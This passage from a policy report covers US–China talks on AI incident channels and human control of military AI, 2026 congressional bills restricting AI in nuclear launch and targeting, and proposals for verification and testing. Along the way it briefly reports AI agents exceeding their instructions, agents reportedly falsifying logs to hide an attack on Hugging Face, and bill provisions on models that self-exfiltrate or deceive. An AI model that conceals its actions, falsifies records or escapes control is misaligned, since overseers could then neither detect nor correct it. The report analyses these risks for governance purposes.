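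The Chinese readout had a different emphasis. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. Those terms describe what people do with AI, so they would not cover a missile-warning program that made an error or an agent that exceeded its instructions, although either could be reported on the incident channel.

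China's agreement to a channel is a change from 2024, when it gave no substantive reply to an American proposal for a crisis hotline. But Berkowitz notes that the governments did not explain what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

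Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, the leaders of both countries should hear of it quickly. For instance, an AI agent built by an American company might break into a Chinese network that carries missile-warning data. Chinese officers could mistake the intrusion for the start of an American attack, since an enemy planning a first strike would want to blind them. A prompt message from Washington that the agent had acted on its own might prevent a dangerous mistake.

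For that to work, Washington would have to know about the incident before Beijing reacted to it. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that technical staff should handle the work. Each stage takes time, and a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. The agents may add to the delay by hiding what they did, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. VOA mentions reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attack on the AI company Hugging Face by falsifying logs.

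Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government preparing an attack would have a strong reason to blame the first signs of it on a runaway program. The sender could include evidence, such as a technical record of the agent's actions, but officers would need time to check it. Exchanging messages about harmless incidents in peacetime could help, because each side would learn how the other reports incidents and how accurate its reports are.

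Secrecy is another problem. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but only if it protected sensitive information. A government that reported a failure in its nuclear command system would reveal a weakness to the rival most able to exploit it, so it would be least willing to report the incidents that rival most needs to hear about. If a Chinese warning program failed, for example, Beijing might prefer to repair it quietly.

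Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might be near the most the relationship could support. China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. He still saw some value in a dialogue that helped each government understand the risks.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

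Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit. On 10 November, he told an audience in New York that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met again, during the annual Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

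The presidents met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

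Neither government put this agreement into a written statement after the talks, VOA reports. In the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump in China's Shenzhen* (People's Daily, 2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions, and the agency presented the statement as his view, not as something the presidents had agreed. China's embassy in Washington used almost the same words, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, which also reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi planned to work together on reasonable rules for AI.

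The White House announced in September that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". In the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence", but Xi talked about artificial intelligence.

Several facts support Bessent's account. He was with Trump when the meeting began, and ten days earlier he had said that keeping human judgement in command would be on the agenda. What he described is also close to what China had already published in its white paper. China's silence about the military part is weak evidence against him, because its main readout of the Lima meeting also omitted the presidents' remarks on restraint in military AI, which a spokesperson supplied a few hours later.

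Alternatively, Xi may have given his usual general formula about human control, and Bessent may have applied it to military decisions when he described the meeting. Both explanations fit the published accounts. Confirmation of the military part from the Chinese foreign ministry would settle the matter.

### The three-way declaration of the same day

Trump and Xi then met Vladimir Putin, and the three presidents released a joint text with four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supply, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear weapons. In the last, they "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control.

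The declaration does not mention human control, although all three governments had accepted some form of the principle. A shared sentence would have added Russia to what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. The omission does not show that anybody refused, since the text is very short and also leaves out the war in Ukraine. The presidents could still take up AI in the nuclear-risk dialogue.

However, they set no timetable for that dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply. Wang Yi, by then China's foreign minister, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war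 but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

Bessent told CNBC that there had also been "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews. He described this separately from the agreement on military AI, and none of the public accounts of the day connects the two subjects.

### Wider than Lima and weaker in form

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, still covers nuclear launch, because firing nuclear weapons is a major military action by any definition. The table compares the understanding with the Lima statement.

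| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions that SI makes"; "major military actions" |
| The human's part | "Human control" | Humans "involved"; SI not "autonomous" |
| Force | Matching sentences in both governments' published accounts | One American official's description in an interview |

The main gain from the Shenzhen understanding is in conventional war, where it would not allow software to start a strike on an enemy's missile launchers by itself. An AI-directed strike of this kind could push leaders to consider using nuclear weapons, and the earlier commitments do not apply until they do. The restriction matters most if both sides come to rely on systems that react faster than their commanders.

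How much further the understanding goes depends on which of Bessent's phrases one uses. Read literally, "any military decisions that SI makes" would require a person to take part each time a filter discarded a false missile track or an air-defence gun fired at an incoming rocket, which neither president is likely to have meant. "Major military actions" is more realistic but might exclude a single drone strike or a limited cyberattack, either of which could start a crisis between nuclear-armed states.

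The narrower phrase does not cover a false warning, because reporting an attack is not a military action. The broader phrase might cover it if the program's assessment counts as a decision. Even then, the understanding would require only that a human be involved, and an officer who accepted the assessment after a glance would meet that requirement.

"Involved" is a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed. Bessent's other condition, that SI must not be "autonomous", may be stronger. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can count as autonomous even when an operator is watching and could stop it. If that meaning applied, human supervision of this kind would not be enough for a major attack. Bessent did not say that the presidents had agreed on a definition.

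Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks the missing definitions are dangerous. He told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. They would still comply with the understanding because they would be involved in every decision.

Without a written text, American officers and legislators who opposed an automatic system also have little to cite to their government. They have only Treasury Secretary Bessent's summary on television, which varied within a single interview, and Bessent has no authority over the armed forces or their nuclear command. Chinese officers have even less to cite, because their government has published nothing about military decisions from the meeting.

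The two countries' tense rivalry over technology could also weaken the understanding. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right, since keeping a person involved in a major attack doesn't require either side to give up chips or models. But the understanding is unwritten, so if relations worsened, either government could easily let it lapse without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

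## The American dispute over military AI rules in 2026

While the Trump administration was telling other governments that humans would control American nuclear weapons, it was rewriting its military AI rules to speed up adoption. Several members of Congress responded with bills that would ban some uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to permit it "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today took this to mean that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. In his AI strategy memorandum of the same day, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (reported in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

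Hegseth was thus accepting some risk of misaligned AI in exchange for speed. That may be reasonable for software that schedules aircraft repairs, where people can correct mistakes. It is much harder to defend in missile warning, because the existing system works without advanced AI and a mistaken launch is irreversible.

The order soon led to a break with Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces were already using. The company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said its guidelines already ruled out such uses, but Anthropic doubted they were enough. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon then ended the contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to cut ties with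 it. Anthropic sued over the designation.

Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear weapons. A rule against fully autonomous weapons might have kept Claude out of a system that launched missiles by itself, but it would not have stopped an analyst from using Claude to summarise intelligence for nuclear planners.

The "any lawful use" policy still matters for nuclear command because it lets only the law limit how a vendor's model is used. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act only declares that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, so a vendor that wanted to keep its model out of the launch process could not easily argue that such a use was unlawful. A statutory ban would prohibit that use for every vendor's model without requiring the Pentagon to accept a company's own limit.

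### The June memorandum and the rules already in place

In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). He also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the directive every year. Basumallik and colleagues quote his instruction that AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could follow that instruction and still give people in the chain of command a false warning.

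The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. An earlier defence act requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they should learn of a new edition even if it is not publicised. A rewrite would probably matter more for drones than for nuclear launch, because the 2023 edition already did not cover warning and planning software.

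It is also unclear whether the nuclear clause of the Biden administration's October 2024 framework remained in force. Some evidence suggests that it, or an equivalent rule, was in force in mid-2026. MeriTalk described another bill, the HALO Act, as codifying restrictions "already reflected in DOD policy", including a ban on removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. That policy could be the framework's clause or the pledge that the United States restated to the NPT conference in May.

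Congress does not seem to have added a rule on nuclear launch to the fiscal 2026 defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*). The act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. None of those that Basumallik and colleagues highlight concerns nuclear launch, and neither do any in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which covers only a selection.

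Two of the act's general provisions could still affect nuclear command. One requires the Pentagon to develop standard tests for its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, may have fewer users than that. A tool for missile-warning crews or nuclear planners could easily have fewer than 500.

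The other provision sets up a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. By 31 January 2027, the committee must give Congress a strategy that includes guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". It has no staff or budget of its own, and as of the end of June there was no public sign that it had met.

### Slotkin's ban on execution

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban.

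Under this clause, the Pentagon could not replace launch crews with an AI system or use one to determine when a warhead explodes. It might also have to give up General Neuman's idea of using AI to choose the safest path for sending a president's order, if lawyers treated sending the order as part of executing the launch. The clause does not restrict the use of AI for warning, advice or choosing targets.

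The clause is narrower than its sponsor's stated aim. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office wrote in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that only the president should decide to launch, "not machines". If software made that decision and sent the crews a valid order, people would still carry it out, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that nobody had broken the law.

### Gillibrand's ban on targeting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or for carrying out a nuclear launch or detonation. The launch ban closely follows Slotkin's wording, but the targeting ban is new.

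The targeting ban would affect work that planners do long before a crisis. They could not let an AI system choose which bases or command posts to include in a strike option. They could probably still use AI to match weapons to targets that people had chosen or to plan a bomber's route, since neither task selects a target. Strategic Command wants to prepare new options in minutes instead of hours, which would be harder if people had to pick every target.

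It is unclear whether the ban covers a program that only proposes targets. Gillibrand's office called the ban "absolute" in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), and a planner who accepted a program's list would, in ordinary language, have used AI to select targets. But another part of the bill would make it Pentagon policy that AI may be used for "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision support, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgement. The department could cite that policy to defend a tool that ranked targets for a person to approve.

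Gillibrand also went further than the other sponsors on warning and advice. She would require a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve "high-consequence" AI in writing before the forces use it. The bill's definition of this category includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", so a missile-warning program should qualify. Before approving it, the official would have to make sure that the department had:

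- tested it in realistic conditions, with an enemy's interference where feasible;
- recorded its known limitations and the ways it can fail;
- given operators clear procedures for overriding it or switching it off;
- prepared a fallback in case it behaved strangely;
- arranged to keep logs and monitor it in service.

The people accountable for the program would also need access to the information behind its main outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". For a warning officer, that could mean seeing the satellite data as well as the software's assessment. The qualification weakens the rule for language models, because their developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

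The drafting leaves some doubt about how much of this would apply. In a separate list, the bill sets out uses that the defence secretary must designate as high-consequence. The list includes nuclear targeting, launch and detonation, but not nuclear command as a whole, so a reluctant secretary might argue that warning software needed no designation. Oddly, these three uses would also go to a senior official for approval, even though the bill forbids them.

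Gillibrand addressed misaligned AI more directly than Slotkin. Companies that supply advanced models would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon if a model tried to copy itself out of their control, and seven days to report deceptive behaviour or "unauthorized autonomous action" that they had not already disclosed. The Pentagon would then have a week to inform Congress.

Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Gillibrand had no Senate co-sponsors when she announced the bill. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence act.

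### The Coons–Reed text and the committee draft

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the leading Democrats on defence spending and on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under continuous human oversight. It would bar the defence secretary from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise.

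This clause fills the gap in Slotkin's because it would bar software from deciding to launch, even if human crews carried out the order. Since it covers autonomy as well as AI, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger of the kind Soviet designers considered for Perimeter. It would probably forbid Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode too, because the word "initiate" makes it hard to argue that the president's peacetime choice was the relevant decision.

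But the clause does not cover execution. If the president ordered a strike, the Pentagon could let software carry out the order without the launch crews and still comply with the ban. That would go against section 1638, which calls for positive human actions at that stage, but that section has no penalty.

On the more natural reading, the clause forbids software to make the decision but allows it to recommend one. On a very broad reading, using AI "for the decision" might also include using it to advise the president, but Coons and Reed are unlikely to have meant this. The same sentence covers autonomy, and warning satellites already detect missiles and automatically send data to help the president decide, so the broad reading would outlaw much of the existing warning system.

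Other parts of the bill might have covered advisory software through reviews and testing, including a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior". But the exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that a warning program needs no review. None of the exceptions applies to the nuclear ban. The general requirement for human oversight would last only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), but the nuclear ban has no such end point.

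The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the Coons–Reed text in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which it completed in June. The committee's version would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted in Arms Control Today. The added words "or detonation" would stop software from deciding to set off a weapon already in flight or in storage. The committee left out Gillibrand's targeting ban. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the clause as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which sounds broader than a ban on letting AI decide to launch them.

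| Use of AI | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Coons–Reed | Committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Not clearly forbidden | Against the bill's policy; not clearly banned | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Carrying out a launch order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selecting nuclear targets | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warning and advice | Allowed | Allowed, probably with senior approval | Allowed | Allowed |

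If a program falsely reported an attack and the president ordered a launch in response, nobody would have violated any of the four nuclear bans. None of them includes the word "informing", which the administration kept when it restated the American pledge in May. Banning AI from both deciding on and executing a launch would have blocked the direct routes to an AI launch more completely than banning only one, but no sponsor combined the two.

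The committee draft also reinforces an existing ban on reducing the alert level of land-based missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. Those missiles are the main reason a president might feel pressed to act on a warning within minutes. The draft would therefore leave the launch decision to a human but preserve the conditions that allow the least time to question software output.

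### The argument over statutory limits

The Pentagon opposes new limits because it says its own rules are sufficient and delay is dangerous. It had told Anthropic that its guidelines prohibited AI from deciding by itself to kill a target. Hegseth made the argument about delay in his memorandum, and even the sponsors accept part of it. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) warns that the United States could lose "decisive military advantage" if it fails to match Chinese and Russian investment in military AI.

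Statutes can also become outdated as the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues, who favour more congressional oversight, suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons might expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. This makes more sense for rules on testing methods than for a ban on letting software decide to launch, because the reason for the ban does not depend on how well current models perform.

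The argument that existing rules are sufficient is also weaker than it appears for nuclear launch. If the Pentagon already forbids AI to make this decision, a law with the same ban would not restrict it further. The law would only constrain a future secretary who wanted to change the policy, which is what its sponsors intend. The Pentagon has a better objection to bans on using AI for execution and targeting, because they could prohibit useful software. For example, AI that found a working route for the president's order after an attack might reduce the chance of an unauthorised launch or one based on a garbled order.

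Gillibrand argued that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". She had also called for an investigation of the February strike on an Iranian girls' school, including whether AI had helped select the target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed the strike on outdated information in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. The school had once belonged to a military compound, and Baker wrote that people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". A similar error could occur in a nuclear target list or an intelligence assessment, and a ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent it.

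Slotkin argued that the dispute with Anthropic might not have happened if the Pentagon's guidelines had already been law. This is plausible for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the two subjects in dispute. An administration that dislikes vendors' restrictions might therefore accept some statutory ones to avoid such disputes. Before the markup began, Republicans on the Senate committee agreed to put the AI rules in the draft, known as the base text. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," Slotkin told NOTUS for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

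Some critics thought the bills did too little. González, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. The nuclear clauses are prohibitions, but they do not cover most uses of AI in nuclear planning and warning.

In July three House members, a Republican and two Democrats, proposed a rule that would do more to guard against bad advice. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that for the first five years after the law took effect, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. The rule covers targets in general, but a similar rule for missile warning would preserve the independent second sensor that makes a false alarm easier to recognise.

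A statute would also depend on the administration's willingness to obey it. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has disputed Congress's power to impose some of the limits in the fiscal 2026 act and has refused to follow some of the act's directions. If an administration disobeyed the statute, Congress would have to respond through its control of funding, hearings or, in the extreme, impeachment. The failed 2023 bill was better designed for this because it forbade spending. The committee's clause instead restricts the defence secretary's actions, and its reviews and tests rely partly on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

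### The House version and the unfinished act

The House Armed Services Committee approved a much shorter set of AI rules on 5 June. The rules would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and stops an attack. Neither Arms Control Today nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a nuclear ban in their accounts of the House text. A requirement to identify the responsible commander would add little to nuclear command, where it is already clear that the president gives the order.

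The full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to bring it to the floor failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran, not over its AI rules. Gillibrand, Slotkin and Senator Mark Kelly, who had all sponsored limits on military AI, had also voted against the draft in committee. Kelly cited its cost and Trump's defiance of Congress over the war.

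In mid-November staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises defence companies, lists a proposed command for robotic systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks among the unresolved differences, but not the nuclear clause. The negotiators may have agreed on the clause, or the firm may have omitted it because it matters little to contractors. Negotiators significantly changed the House's nuclear wording in 2024, so the committee draft may not be a reliable guide to the final law.

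Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters he expected Congress to settle the defence act together with the year's military spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). The temporary law that funds the Pentagon runs out on 11 December. If Congress does not pass the defence act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and the committees will have to start again.

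Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, so they would write the next version. Reed, who co-wrote the text on which the nuclear clause is based, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Waiting would give him more control over the wording, and he could try to extend the ban to execution or targeting. But Trump could veto the result, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A compromise in December would put a narrower ban into law sooner.

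## Proposals for making the commitments specific and checkable

No government can see whether another is keeping its promise of human control. Arms control usually avoids this problem by limiting things that outsiders can count or measure. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, and China has an estimated 550, including empty silos. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) argues that governments could check a freeze at those numbers with their own satellites and other remote intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors visit to measure it.

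A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent test for AI. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's future behaviour that all experts would accept.

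Nuclear command software is even harder to inspect. It runs on secret networks, and showing it to inspectors would also show them how to attack it. Even if a government allowed an inspection, its technicians could replace the software the next day.

Researchers have suggested methods that could verify part of a commitment. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that fire a weapon. These inspections could show that no program can launch a missile by itself, but they would miss software that misleads the people who give the order. Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one such proof took about thirteen minutes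 for a fairly small language model. A proof also covers only the software that a government declares.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests monitoring computing power because it leaves a measurable footprint. This would work better for the training of very large models than for a missile-warning filter, which might run on an ordinary server. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits, because verification would be daunting even with very intrusive inspections. Most proposals since 2024 therefore rely heavily on each government checking itself.

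### Shared definitions

In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the United States and China agree on what "meaningful human control" means. He warned that they could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published their ideas through an unofficial dialogue between the two countries.

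Drafters could base the definition of a human in the loop on past practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, this has historically been someone who checks and analyses what the command system reports, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. An agreement with that definition would extend China's and India's commitments to cover warning, which their statements leave out. It would still have to specify what data the person must see, how much time they need and whether they may refuse. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, recommend discussing specific functions and systems separately from the wider debate on autonomous weapons.

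A good definition of "critical" would limit how much automated systems could influence launch decisions through intelligence assessments. The 2022 pledges leave that possibility open because nobody has defined the term. A UN resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines of this kind. Other governments could check whether a state had published a doctrine that matched the definition, but only the state itself would know whether its warning officers followed it.

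The main drawback of more specific commitments is that they could lose support, since vague wording made it easier for so many governments to accept the principle. Russia already opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, and China might refuse a rule about what its officers must see. According to Su and colleagues, officials from some non-nuclear states object to the principle itself because it may seem to legitimise nuclear use if a human orders it. A failed negotiation could weaken a norm that governments at least repeat. But vague terms also make it hard to hold governments to a commitment. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that Nobel laureates called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations, and every government would say that its own integration was careful.

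### Functions closed to AI

Kimball would require AI that helps with early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Kimball would also bar software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new targets during a nuclear war. Senator Gillibrand's bill would also forbid using software to select targets for war plans. The Arms Control Association is preparing a longer list of such limits with two other institutes, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.

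The targeting rules would limit how much software can shape the president's options. Disconnecting AI from the launch system would prevent AI from launching weapons directly, but a false warning could still reach the president by telephone.

Other proposals address a conventional war that escalates. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. The ban might have to cover every autonomous craft that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, so that no state could evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional.

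Inspectors could in principle confirm that no cable connects warning software to the launch system, but they would need access to a launch centre, which no nuclear state is likely to give them. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to include nuclear command in a strategy for linking sensors and commanders across its forces. This may make it harder for the United States to confirm the separation even in its own systems. A country under cyberattack might detect the intrusion but be unable to tell whether a human had ordered it. A rival could not see how planners had chosen their targets.

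The broadest version would also ban AI from attack assessment. It would do the most to prevent false warnings caused by faulty AI, but it could rule out software that makes warning more reliable, such as the Space Force's false-track filter or a program that spots broken sensors. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that an AI model can recognise patterns in sensor data faster, which could leave leaders more time.

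A narrower rule would let AI sort data and flag possible faults, but only people could give the confidence rating that goes to the president's conference. Crews would still need to see the unprocessed data to check the AI's work.

### One warning route without AI

The nuclear power industry layers its safety systems so that they are very unlikely to fail together, a principle called defence in depth. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear command to follow the same principle. In missile warning, that could mean requiring at least one report to reach leaders by a route that uses no AI. For example, the American ground radars could keep using tracking software with rules written by hand by engineers, with a separate screen, crew and line to the president's conference. The House proposal of July 2026 applies the same idea to targeting by checking AI-generated targets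 against a source that uses no AI.

This rule would make it less likely that merged data makes one error look like two confirmations. If the satellite filter discarded a real launch, the radar crew might still see the missile. The rule would also let engineers improve the satellite software with AI, so it largely avoids the objection to closing attack assessment to AI altogether.

A government could test its own compliance by switching off the AI during an exercise and checking whether the warning still arrived. A rival could find the radar stations in satellite photographs but could not see what software processed their signals.

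A warning is hard to judge when the two routes disagree. In the earlier illustrative example of two independent sensors, leaders who believed only alarms that both sensors gave would miss about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for one sensor alone. If they believed an alarm from either sensor, they would face nearly twice as many false alarms as with one. The radar might also miss a hypersonic glider because it was flying too low, so officers would need to know which attacks each route can detect. Even so, a visible disagreement gives officers a reason to doubt the warning, and a merged display could hide that disagreement.

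### Testing standards and a ceiling on risk

The United States has no known agreed guidance or measures for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command, according to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). Su and colleagues want standards for testing, safety and regular review. They suggest stricter requirements for riskier uses, as in the European Union's law on civilian AI.

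Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then to set measurable targets, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Their model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by 1986 had set the goal that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. A goal of this kind specifies the result and leaves designers to decide how to achieve it.

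Engineers would estimate that chance with an event tree, which starts from one error and follows it through each safeguard. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI system that reports a threat that doesn't exist. The numbers in this table are made up to show the method.

| | Independent backup | Backup that uses the same AI model |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false threat in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
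| Backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Officers fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mistaken launch in a given year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The shared model puts the second system ten times over the ceiling, although its officers and leaders are just as careful as the first system's. The result is also sensitive to human error. If officers accepted 8% of wrong warnings, the adjusted rate at which the West Point cadets accepted wrong AI advice, the first system's risk would rise to 1 in 12.5 million, only just below the ceiling. A full calculation would add up the results for every error that could start such a chain. It could therefore help limit every route that ends in a false warning and show which one most needs work.

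Other governments could verify almost none of this, because the real numbers would be secret, but a government could have its own figures checked. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent audits, and the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* suggests regular audits as a voluntary national measure. The auditors would need security clearances, so the public would have to trust them.

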